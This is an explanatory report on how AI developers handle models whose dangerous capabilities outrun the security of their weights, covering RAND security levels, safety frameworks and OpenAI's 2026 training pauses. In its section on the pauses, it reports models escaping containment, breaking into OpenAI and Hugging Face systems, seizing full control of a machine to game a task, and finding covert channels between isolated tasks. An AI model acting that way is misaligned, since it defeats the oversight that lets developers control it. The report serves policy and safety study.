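# What AI developers can do when a model's capabilities outrun the security of its weights

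## Model weights, security levels and capability thresholds

The companies that build the most advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have to prevent people from using those models to do serious harm. They do this partly by limiting what a released product will do, and partly through security that stops anyone from stealing a copy of the model itself. A developer may train a model that could help a criminal group or a hostile state when the buildings, hardware and staff procedures needed to guard that model are still months or years away. It then has to decide whether to stop, lock the model down, destroy part of what it has made, or carry on.

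### What a thief gets

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The developer also saves copies of the weights during this process, called checkpoints, to recover from faults or test the model's progress. Anyone who obtains a checkpoint can run it, so someone could steal a working model well before its release.

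Nearly all the expense of a model lies in producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the main study of how to protect them, by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The figures are old, but they give a sense of how much a thief saves by not paying for the research, the data and the training. He needs only hardware to run the copy and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which he may be able to infer from the weights themselves.

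Misuse through a product is a different problem from theft of the weights. A chatbot user sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and it can watch for suspicious use and close an account or tighten a filter when it finds trouble. Someone who steals the weights escapes all of these controls. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, pointed out that whoever holds the weights can strip out the model's safety training (Thiergart, 2025).

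The developer also cannot get the stolen copy back. It can fix the security flaw that the thief used, but by then the thief can duplicate the file, sell it or post it online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likens stolen weights to deliberately published ones, except that stolen weights may come without any mitigations. A thief also has no reputation, customers or legal department to restrain him.

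As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The absence of confirmed thefts since then is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-end state operations they knew of had never become public.

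### The five security levels

How well a company's model weights are protected depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by ability, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Who might mount them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; more experienced hackers firing at random |
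| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
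| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

The wording is more cautious for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations in question. For a developer with a dangerous model, the big step is from SL3 to SL4, because the attacker changes from a gang or a rogue employee to a government.

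RAND counted 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes to the weights, in nine categories covering buildings, suppliers and staff as well as software. Eight of the vectors are probably infeasible for any attacker up to the SL3 class but feasible for states. Strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another, so a company cannot reach a higher security level by improving its software security while neglecting its hiring.

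The requirements rise steeply with each level. At SL3, authorised staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, behind two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, and weights that aren't being used to serve customers must be kept on a network with no outside connection.

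In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It added that realising all the SL5 measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". RAND did not say that this assistance would be enough, and some of the equipment did not exist yet.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gathers the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Their proposals for governments include sharing classified intelligence about threats, vetting staff who have sensitive access, and funding protections that no company could justify commercially. The experts ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage first in importance. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, though the company is unlikely to be able to sell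 deterrence.

These security levels are approximate. RAND offers its lists of protections as benchmarks and says they are not a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Placing a company "at SL3" is therefore a judgement on which competent assessors could differ.

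### Where developers stand now

The most recent estimate comes from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, in the *Financial Times* of 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

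Two of the sources are anonymous, and Reuters said it could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact level assigned, since much of what separates one level from the next can't be seen from outside, but it is a weaker objection to the main finding. According to Faisal, Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 treated state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, along with sophisticated insiders, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as its Claude Opus 4 or beyond, and that no other leading developer's was either.

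Earlier estimates point the same way. In May 2026 Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described the leading companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. Bearman's *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) also credits Anthropic with some protections at or near SL4, such as a rule that only approved programs may run and a cap on how much data can flow out. The cap works through the network, whereas SL4 calls for hardware. A year earlier, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry effort to make SL5 achievable, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody states such things publicly.

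The estimates come from three people using three different methods, so they don't establish a trend. If they are roughly right, security at the leading companies changed by less than one level in about eighteen months, and none of these companies has reached the levels meant to stop state attackers.

Known incidents suggest that even SL3 may be a generous rating in places. Bearman reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. In September researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Using a model or getting into a company's systems is not the same as stealing the weights, but these intruders were not governments. The companies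 do seem to take the threat from states seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes them recruiting former intelligence staff to counter it.

### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

How much security a model needs depends on what a thief could do with it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will need stronger protections, such as the ability to give someone with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon. Developers link these thresholds to protections in documents called safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR,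 an independent evaluator of AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Eleven covered the security of weights, and eight set conditions for halting development. Developers test their models against the thresholds before release and, in many cases, during training.

### How the gap opens

A security gap is the period after a model crosses a capability threshold and before the security called for at that threshold is in place. The frameworks exist partly to prevent such gaps, but one can occur even when a developer is paying attention.

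One reason is that developers don't set a model's abilities individually. They choose the data and the amount of computing, train the model, and then test it to find out what it can do. A single training run can produce a model that crosses a threshold its predecessor was well short of, and the weights already exist by the time a test reveals this. Bearman gives Mythos Preview as the recent example in hacking, and considers a similar jump in biology plausible within six to twelve months of May 2026. He also warns that companies may never test some of the models they use only internally, such as versions without safeguards that they keep for research. In that case, a model's capabilities can outrun the security of its weights without anyone noticing.

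Protection against states takes far longer to develop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the same industry effort, plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To defend against such an attacker, a developer needs purpose-built facilities and AI chips with security features that take years to design. It has to discuss those features with chip makers while the chips are still being designed. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff thoroughly enough. Its goal is for developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of choosing to, assuming they have already done the years of preparation.

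Buildings may be the hardest part to fix late. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a 2025 study of American data centres, warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could refit them to the necessary security standard.

Model capabilities are advancing faster than security. Bearman cites the British government's assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. If that pace held, they would double eight times between the draft standard's publication in March 2026 and the end of 2028, the earlier of its two target years. Better models also help attackers, so a company whose defences stay the same will become easier to steal from. By Bearman's figures, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has shrunk from 9.7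 months in 2022 to ten hours.

Better security is the lasting remedy, but it arrives late, and the developer has to do something with the model in the meantime. It has five main options, which it can combine:

- It can pause training, so that the model grows no more capable while security catches up.
- It can restrict who and what can reach the model, by holding back release and by cutting the number of staff and systems with access.
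- It can delete the dangerous checkpoints, so that there is nothing left to steal.
- It can remove the dangerous capability and keep the rest of the model, so that a stolen copy is less use to an attacker.
- It can proceed, and accept the risk of theft for the sake of what the model offers.

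## What developers' policies require when security falls short

In a safety framework, a developer promises to protect a model that crosses a capability threshold, or to do something else if it can't. The developer writes the framework, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and can revise the framework.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

The process starts with tests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met that standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Effective compute expresses every kind of improvement as the amount of extra computing power that would have produced the same gain. Assessors had to test a version of the model without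 its safety training, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to give detailed information about them, and a thief can remove the refusal. They also had to allow for what a realistic attacker could add with further training, better prompts and software tools.

Such tests can easily understate what a model can do. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations in the first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

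OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can follow these with slower "deep dives", such as trials in a biology laboratory or a review by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, weighs the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided, and informed the board before going ahead with a release. At both companies, the person who decides whether a model is dangerous also runs the business that a pause would hurt.

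Anthropic's policy required assessors to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If they couldn't, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that, for a "substantial period", it might have models that it could not show to be either close to a threshold or unlikely to reach it.

Holden Karnofsky helped devise this type of policy in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that there was a low risk of a model helping people with basic scientific training to make biological or similar weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

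OpenAI's framework leaves doubtful cases to "holistic judgment", but the company has also acted before it was sure that a model had reached a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and the opinions of experts. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Because OpenAI had acted on the doubt, it had begun tightening security more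 than three weeks earlier.

### What has to follow

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that the company could not supply at once, the company would act "promptly" to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, though the policy set no deadline.

Anthropic would begin with interim measures, which had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard but be faster or simpler to put in place. For security, the policy's example was storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve these measures, and had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults about the policy.

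If no interim measure were adequate, Anthropic would have to destroy the model. The wording is unqualified: "we will delete model weights." If a product's safeguards were inadequate, the company would only have to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one until it had fixed the problem. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to do either, since it expected interim protections to be available.

The pause in training applied alongside the other measures as soon as Anthropic found that it lacked the security a model needed, not as a last resort after deletion. Until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place, the company would not train another model as capable as that one. It would track the effective compute of any model in training and stop the run if it reached the existing model's level. On a plain reading, protecting the existing weights with interim measures did not entitle the company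 to train a new model, although the policy left ambiguities to the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. Weak product safeguards would not stop training, because Anthropic considered meeting the security standard sufficient for training to continue.

All of this concerned ASL-3. Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for ASL-4, the level meant to stop thieves working for states. The sequence is no longer in force. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. By the end of May, the policy was at version 3.3.

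OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches the lower one, High, must have suitable security controls during development. If the danger is in biology, chemistry or hacking, the model must also have safeguards against misuse before release. The security controls are general practices such as encryption, strict limits on access, and outside audits. OpenAI does not say which class of attacker these controls should defeat, so an outsider would struggle to match them to one of RAND's security levels.

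For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, pointed out that the company had not specified any as of April 2025. Read literally, the rule lets development resume once OpenAI has described these measures in a document, even if it has not applied them. A separate clause partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during its development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. OpenAI therefore has to apply protections, but it decides whether they are enough.

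OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models got that far, but it had not done so when Astra arrived. In its announcement of 7 August, the company introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It did not say whether these controls were the missing Critical standard. If they were, the halt ended almost immediately. Otherwise, any training of Astra that continued is hard to reconcile with the rule.

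Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Late in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. This would move the burden of proof to an earlier point. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the idea. Its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explained how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European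 Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quotes at length, sets out when the company will consider the risk from a model acceptable for "further development or deployment", but it does not order the company to stop. A model can pass this test if its security is at the recommended level. The company can also judge lower security adequate on other grounds, such as parity with comparable models elsewhere, and these conditions are only examples. A model that fails the test presumably can't proceed, but the passage does not specify what should happen to its weights in the meantime. In an April 2026 addition to its announcement of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 3.1, which adds "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. The company says it applies security measures before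 a model reaches the framework's critical capability levels, which would help prevent capabilities from outrunning security.

Other developers' rules vary a good deal. These come from the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Developer | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | It cannot achieve the security level a model needs | Pause further development of the model's capabilities |
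| Microsoft | It finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Pause development and deployment until mitigations catch up |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development |
| Magic | A model passes set benchmark scores before adequate tests for dangerous capabilities exist | Halt development until the tests are ready |
| Amazon | Its safeguards cannot adequately control a critical capability | Do not release the model |
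| xAI | A model answers one in 20 or more restricted questions on biology and chemistry | Do not release the model |

G42's rule addresses weight theft most directly, because it makes weak security a reason to stop training even if everything else is in order. Microsoft's could have the same effect if the company counted theft among the risks it could not mitigate. Amazon's and xAI's rules concern release, so they don't prevent the theft of a dangerous model that is withheld from customers. Magic's rule is unusual in treating a lack of good tests as a reason to stop. Without such a rule, a developer can avoid finding a dangerous capability by lacking the tests to detect it.

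### Declining to declare a threshold crossed

These responses begin only after the developer finds that its model has reached the capability threshold. If it concludes that the model is below the threshold, there is no security gap under the policy, even if that conclusion is wrong. A company stands to gain more from that conclusion when the required response is harsher.

Karnofsky, writing from inside Anthropic, says the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross two of the higher thresholds in its old policy within about two years. These were the ability to give substantial help to a state's weapons programme and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Both implied a need for security that could withstand state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting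 the company's work so severely that the effect would be the same.

Declaring either threshold crossed would therefore have meant that Anthropic paused alone. Karnofsky thought this could be "extremely damaging to the company" and would do the public little good. He writes that risk assessment became subject to "distortive pressures". There seemed to be enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, and similar pressure to find that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not believe these pressures led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

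Karnofsky has a stake in this account, because he led the rewriting that removed the consequences he complains of, and the distortion is one of his main arguments for that rewriting. But he was close enough to see the commercial pressure on safety assessments, which few companies volunteer, so his testimony is good evidence that the pressure existed. It can't show whether the pressure changed any finding, and someone who worked under it may find that hard to judge.

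The rule for doubtful cases should help here because it counts uncertainty against the company, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A strict reader of the policy might ask how subjective an assessment can be before it no longer counts as the showing the policy requires.

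The answer made very little difference in that case. The ASL-3 Security Standard was already in force, so finding that the model had crossed the threshold would not have created a security gap. Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The same slow loss of confidence would have been much more serious at the thresholds Karnofsky was worried about, where the response was a pause.

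Astra is the best evidence that burdensome consequences do not always prevent a company from declaring a threshold crossed. OpenAI made its finding quickly and in public, although the stricter controls that followed, together with other security work that summer, brought what OpenAI calls "great cost and delays to frontier research". It may have helped that OpenAI had never written down what a Critical model required, so it could choose a response it was able to carry out.

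Removing the consequences can also weaken a company's incentive to improve. Karnofsky credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to defend its models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) more strongly than it otherwise would have. He concludes that a tough requirement works when the company can meet it with effort, but distorts judgement when the company can't. This is plausible, but uncomfortable for anyone worried about theft by states, because security against states is the requirement companies are furthest from meeting.

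### Changing the standard

A developer that accepts that its security falls short can still close the gap by lowering the requirement, since companies revise their own frameworks. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose changes, the board would approve them after consulting the Trust, and the company would publish the new text before it took effect.

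Many revisions are reasonable, because people who write rules for technology that does not exist yet will get some of them wrong. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required ASL-3 protections if a model showed an early ability to replicate and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company made that ability a checkpoint, which called for more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically require the protections. It had come to believe that the ability, at the level it had first set, did not justify them. The same revision added a threshold for AI research.

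If a model appears to make one of the catastrophic scenarios in Meta's framework possible, the company pauses development and looks for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it updates the framework with new scenarios and reassesses the model. This makes sense if the original scenario overlooked a real obstacle, but it also means that Meta changes the test after seeing the result, while the model's development is on hold.

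Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025 and activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, changed a footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 Security Standard does not have to protect against. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. The amendment, which Anthropic calls a minor revision, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state.

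The footnote defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. An employee counts as a sophisticated insider if he has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. A "basic" insider has neither. The standard therefore still covered basic insiders, but no longer covered the employees who could take the weights most easily. RAND's SL3, by comparison, is meant to hold even against staff authorised to work with the weights.

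Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, and thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It also reasoned that relatively few employees could steal the model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. For the automation of AI research, the dangers it had in mind generally involved an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not depend on theft.

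The point about jailbreaks may well be right, since a universal jailbreak can spread in an afternoon without anyone stealing the weights. The point about numbers is weaker, because having few potential thieves makes theft less likely but does not limit the damage. A single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. Both arguments are also broader than Anthropic needed. If theft matters so little to these dangers, it is hard to see why the policy required protection against criminal gangs and corporate spies at the same thresholds.

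Whether the amendment saved Anthropic from falling short of its own standard depends on what the old wording required. Karnofsky recalls that people at the company disagreed about this. Some believed that the standard was supposed to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access, which he thinks would have been an unrealistic goal in the time available. Others had always understood it to set a lower bar, which he thinks Anthropic probably met. On that view, the amendment only settled an ambiguity. But the old text explicitly excluded a narrow group of insiders, and the natural inference is that it covered the rest. If so, without the amendment Anthropic would probably have fallen short on the day it activated ASL-3, and would have had to find interim measures, delete the weights or stop training comparable models.

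The change removed Anthropic's obligation to make the weights harder to steal for people with access, though it did not make them any easier to steal that week. In the same footnote, Anthropic committed to strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. Fifteen months later, according to the *Financial Times*, Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope in its risk report.

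## Pausing training

The pause rules in developers' frameworks are based on the idea that a company should not make a more dangerous model if it can't protect the one it has. Stopping a training run prevents the more dangerous model from being made, but it leaves the existing model behind the same security, so the developer has to protect that model by some other means.

### What a pause protects

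Pausing training limits how capable a stolen model would be, but the chance of theft stays about the same because the weights are stored in the same place. Suppose a developer finds that its newest checkpoint can break into well-defended computer systems, and that its own security would not keep out a foreign intelligence agency. If the developer keeps training, an intruder who gets in next month will take a more dangerous checkpoint than the current one.

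The chance of theft adds up over time, because attackers keep working during a pause. A developer that stops training for six months without improving its security gives them six months to steal a model it already considers too dangerous to lose. They would have had the same six months if training had continued, so the pause makes nothing worse, but it only limits the damage a theft could do.

Pausing training protects against weight theft less than it seems to. To restart the run later, the developer has to save its latest state, which is usually the most capable checkpoint the run has produced.

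The effect of a pause also depends on which work the developer stops. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later, and after that the developer tests the model and its employees start to use it. A company can stop one of these activities, continue the others, and still say that it has paused. Any activity that continues keeps copies of the weights loaded on machines that someone might break into.

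The indirect benefits of a pause may be larger than the direct one. With fewer jobs running, fewer machines and employees need access to the weights. The company can move engineers from research to security. A computing cluster is also easier to rebuild while nobody is using it, which mattered a great deal at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training that summer because of what its models had done, not because anyone had tried to steal them. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal-only research model running with reduced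 safeguards.

OpenAI's security staff detected the activity on 19 July and began shutting down the tests. The company then stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code "fairly quickly", OpenAI wrote, and reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

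OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of the training for Astra. It had good reason to pause this stage, because models often run code and use tools during it and can learn bad habits from doing so. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent searched the machine, gave itself full control of it and changed the time directly. The training process rewarded it for this. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, so more training under the same conditions might well have strengthened the habit.

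OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause mention only reinforcement learning, so pretraining may have continued. The company has not given exact dates, but on 18 August it wrote about the two weeks in the past tense, which suggests that they had begun by 4 August at the latest. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, when the pause was already under way or possibly over. The pause was therefore a response to the Hugging Face incident.

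When OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could take actions, and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. At a security conference the same week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

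By 18 August the two weeks were over, but a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them into the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it checked the model's behavior and safeguards in smaller-scale training.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It describes the bigger runs it had held back as training for future versions of Astra, so holding them back was the part of the pause that delayed a more capable successor. If the hold began when the incident was discovered, it lasted just under six weeks.

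On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, the model had built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. In another test, on recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI made the declaration.

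OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with limits on its most advanced hacking features. This was 27 days after the company first said it could not rule out the Critical level.

OpenAI slowed part of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), written during the slowdown, compared OpenAI's measures with Anthropic's and observed that "neither is stopping". But OpenAI did move research staff to security, safety and alignment, and it estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

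The hardening did not prevent another pause. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause began 23 days after the large run had restarted. It covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, so it seems to have been broader than the two-week pause in the summer.

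This second pause can be read in OpenAI's favour, since the new monitoring detected the problem and the company stopped work before it led to another incident like the one at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had also judged its training environment safe enough for its largest run while there was still a hole in it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company later had its strongest models attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

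### Which measures protected the weights

Most of what OpenAI did in these months was meant to stop a model from acting outside its task, and a smaller part was meant to stop people from stealing the model. The announcement of 7 August listed stronger protection and encryption of the weights among several measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, names two measures for Astra's checkpoints, encryption and tighter access control. The table shows roughly how much each main measure protects against each danger.

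| Measure | Against a thief who wants the weights | Against a model acting outside its task |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting checkpoints | Strong for stored copies, if the keys are safe | Little |
| Tighter control over access to weights | Strong against outsiders and most staff | Some, if the model might try to copy itself |
| Cutting research jobs off from the internet | Some, because a large file has fewer ways out | Strong |
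| Running model-written code in isolated virtual machines | Little | Strong |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning and actions | Little, unless the thief works through the model | Strong |
| Training and testing the model to respect limits | None, because a thief can train this away | Strong, if it works |

Encryption makes a stored checkpoint useless to anyone who copies it without the key. But the company normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who reaches the machines at that point may be able to take them. Pausing training helps if it leaves the weights in use on fewer machines. The system card does not explain at which stages the weights stay encrypted or who can get the keys.

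The network measures help both to contain models and to protect their weights from theft. OpenAI's technical report describes controls that look for unusually large transfers and for attempts to smuggle data out. These could also catch someone stealing weights, since weight files are very large. The July incident is a practical reason to treat the two problems together. Before OpenAI stopped them, its own models had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters and had reached passwords and keys for its cloud systems. A human intruder with that access would have been well placed to look for weights.

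However, a thief has routes through staff, suppliers and buildings that a misbehaving model doesn't. OpenAI's plan after the incident covered research infrastructure, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Those priorities were sensible given what had happened, but they don't block most of the routes a foreign intelligence service could use.

OpenAI protected one model much more thoroughly. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated the research model behind the Hugging Face incident, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. Such a model is far harder to steal than one running on thousands of machines. OpenAI could do this because it had never planned to sell the model. Astra, however, was OpenAI's next product, so its weights had to remain in use for testing, further training and then customers.

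There is little sign that the summer's work moved OpenAI up RAND's scale. The *Financial Times* report of 4 December, three months after the release, put the company at or just below SL3. The measures had a different purpose, so the pause isn't to blame for this, but it means the Astra case can't be cited as an example of a developer pausing until its weights were safe from states.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule

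OpenAI's rule requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards. Whether OpenAI obeyed depends partly on when the rule began to apply to Astra.

OpenAI could argue that the rule applied only from 1 September, when the company formally decided that the model was Critical. By then it had spent weeks building controls, and its announcement of the decision also set out which dangers the safeguards had to cover. On that reading, OpenAI never had a Critical model without specified safeguards, and the stoppages in August went beyond what the rule required.

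This reading lets a developer put off the halt by putting off the decision. It also fits poorly with the rest of the framework, where OpenAI wrote that models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level need additional safety and security controls during development and should be treated with "extreme caution". A model that the company has tested and cannot clear seems to belong in that group. But OpenAI lists the halt for the Critical level in a separate table, so it is unclear whether a strong suspicion is enough to trigger it.

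If the rule applied from 7 August, OpenAI followed it for only some of its work. It held its largest run until the new requirements were in place, which is more than the rule literally requires, but it continued some of Astra's training and testing under the new controls. By 18 August it said it had "defined and started implementing" requirements. It was therefore at least partly writing the rules for this work while doing it, which few people who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected.

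OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out how dangerous it was and whether the safeguards worked, and a complete halt would have made both harder. A better rule might have allowed testing and safety research while stopping all work that made the model more capable. OpenAI did not write that exception into the framework, though it had more than a year to do so.

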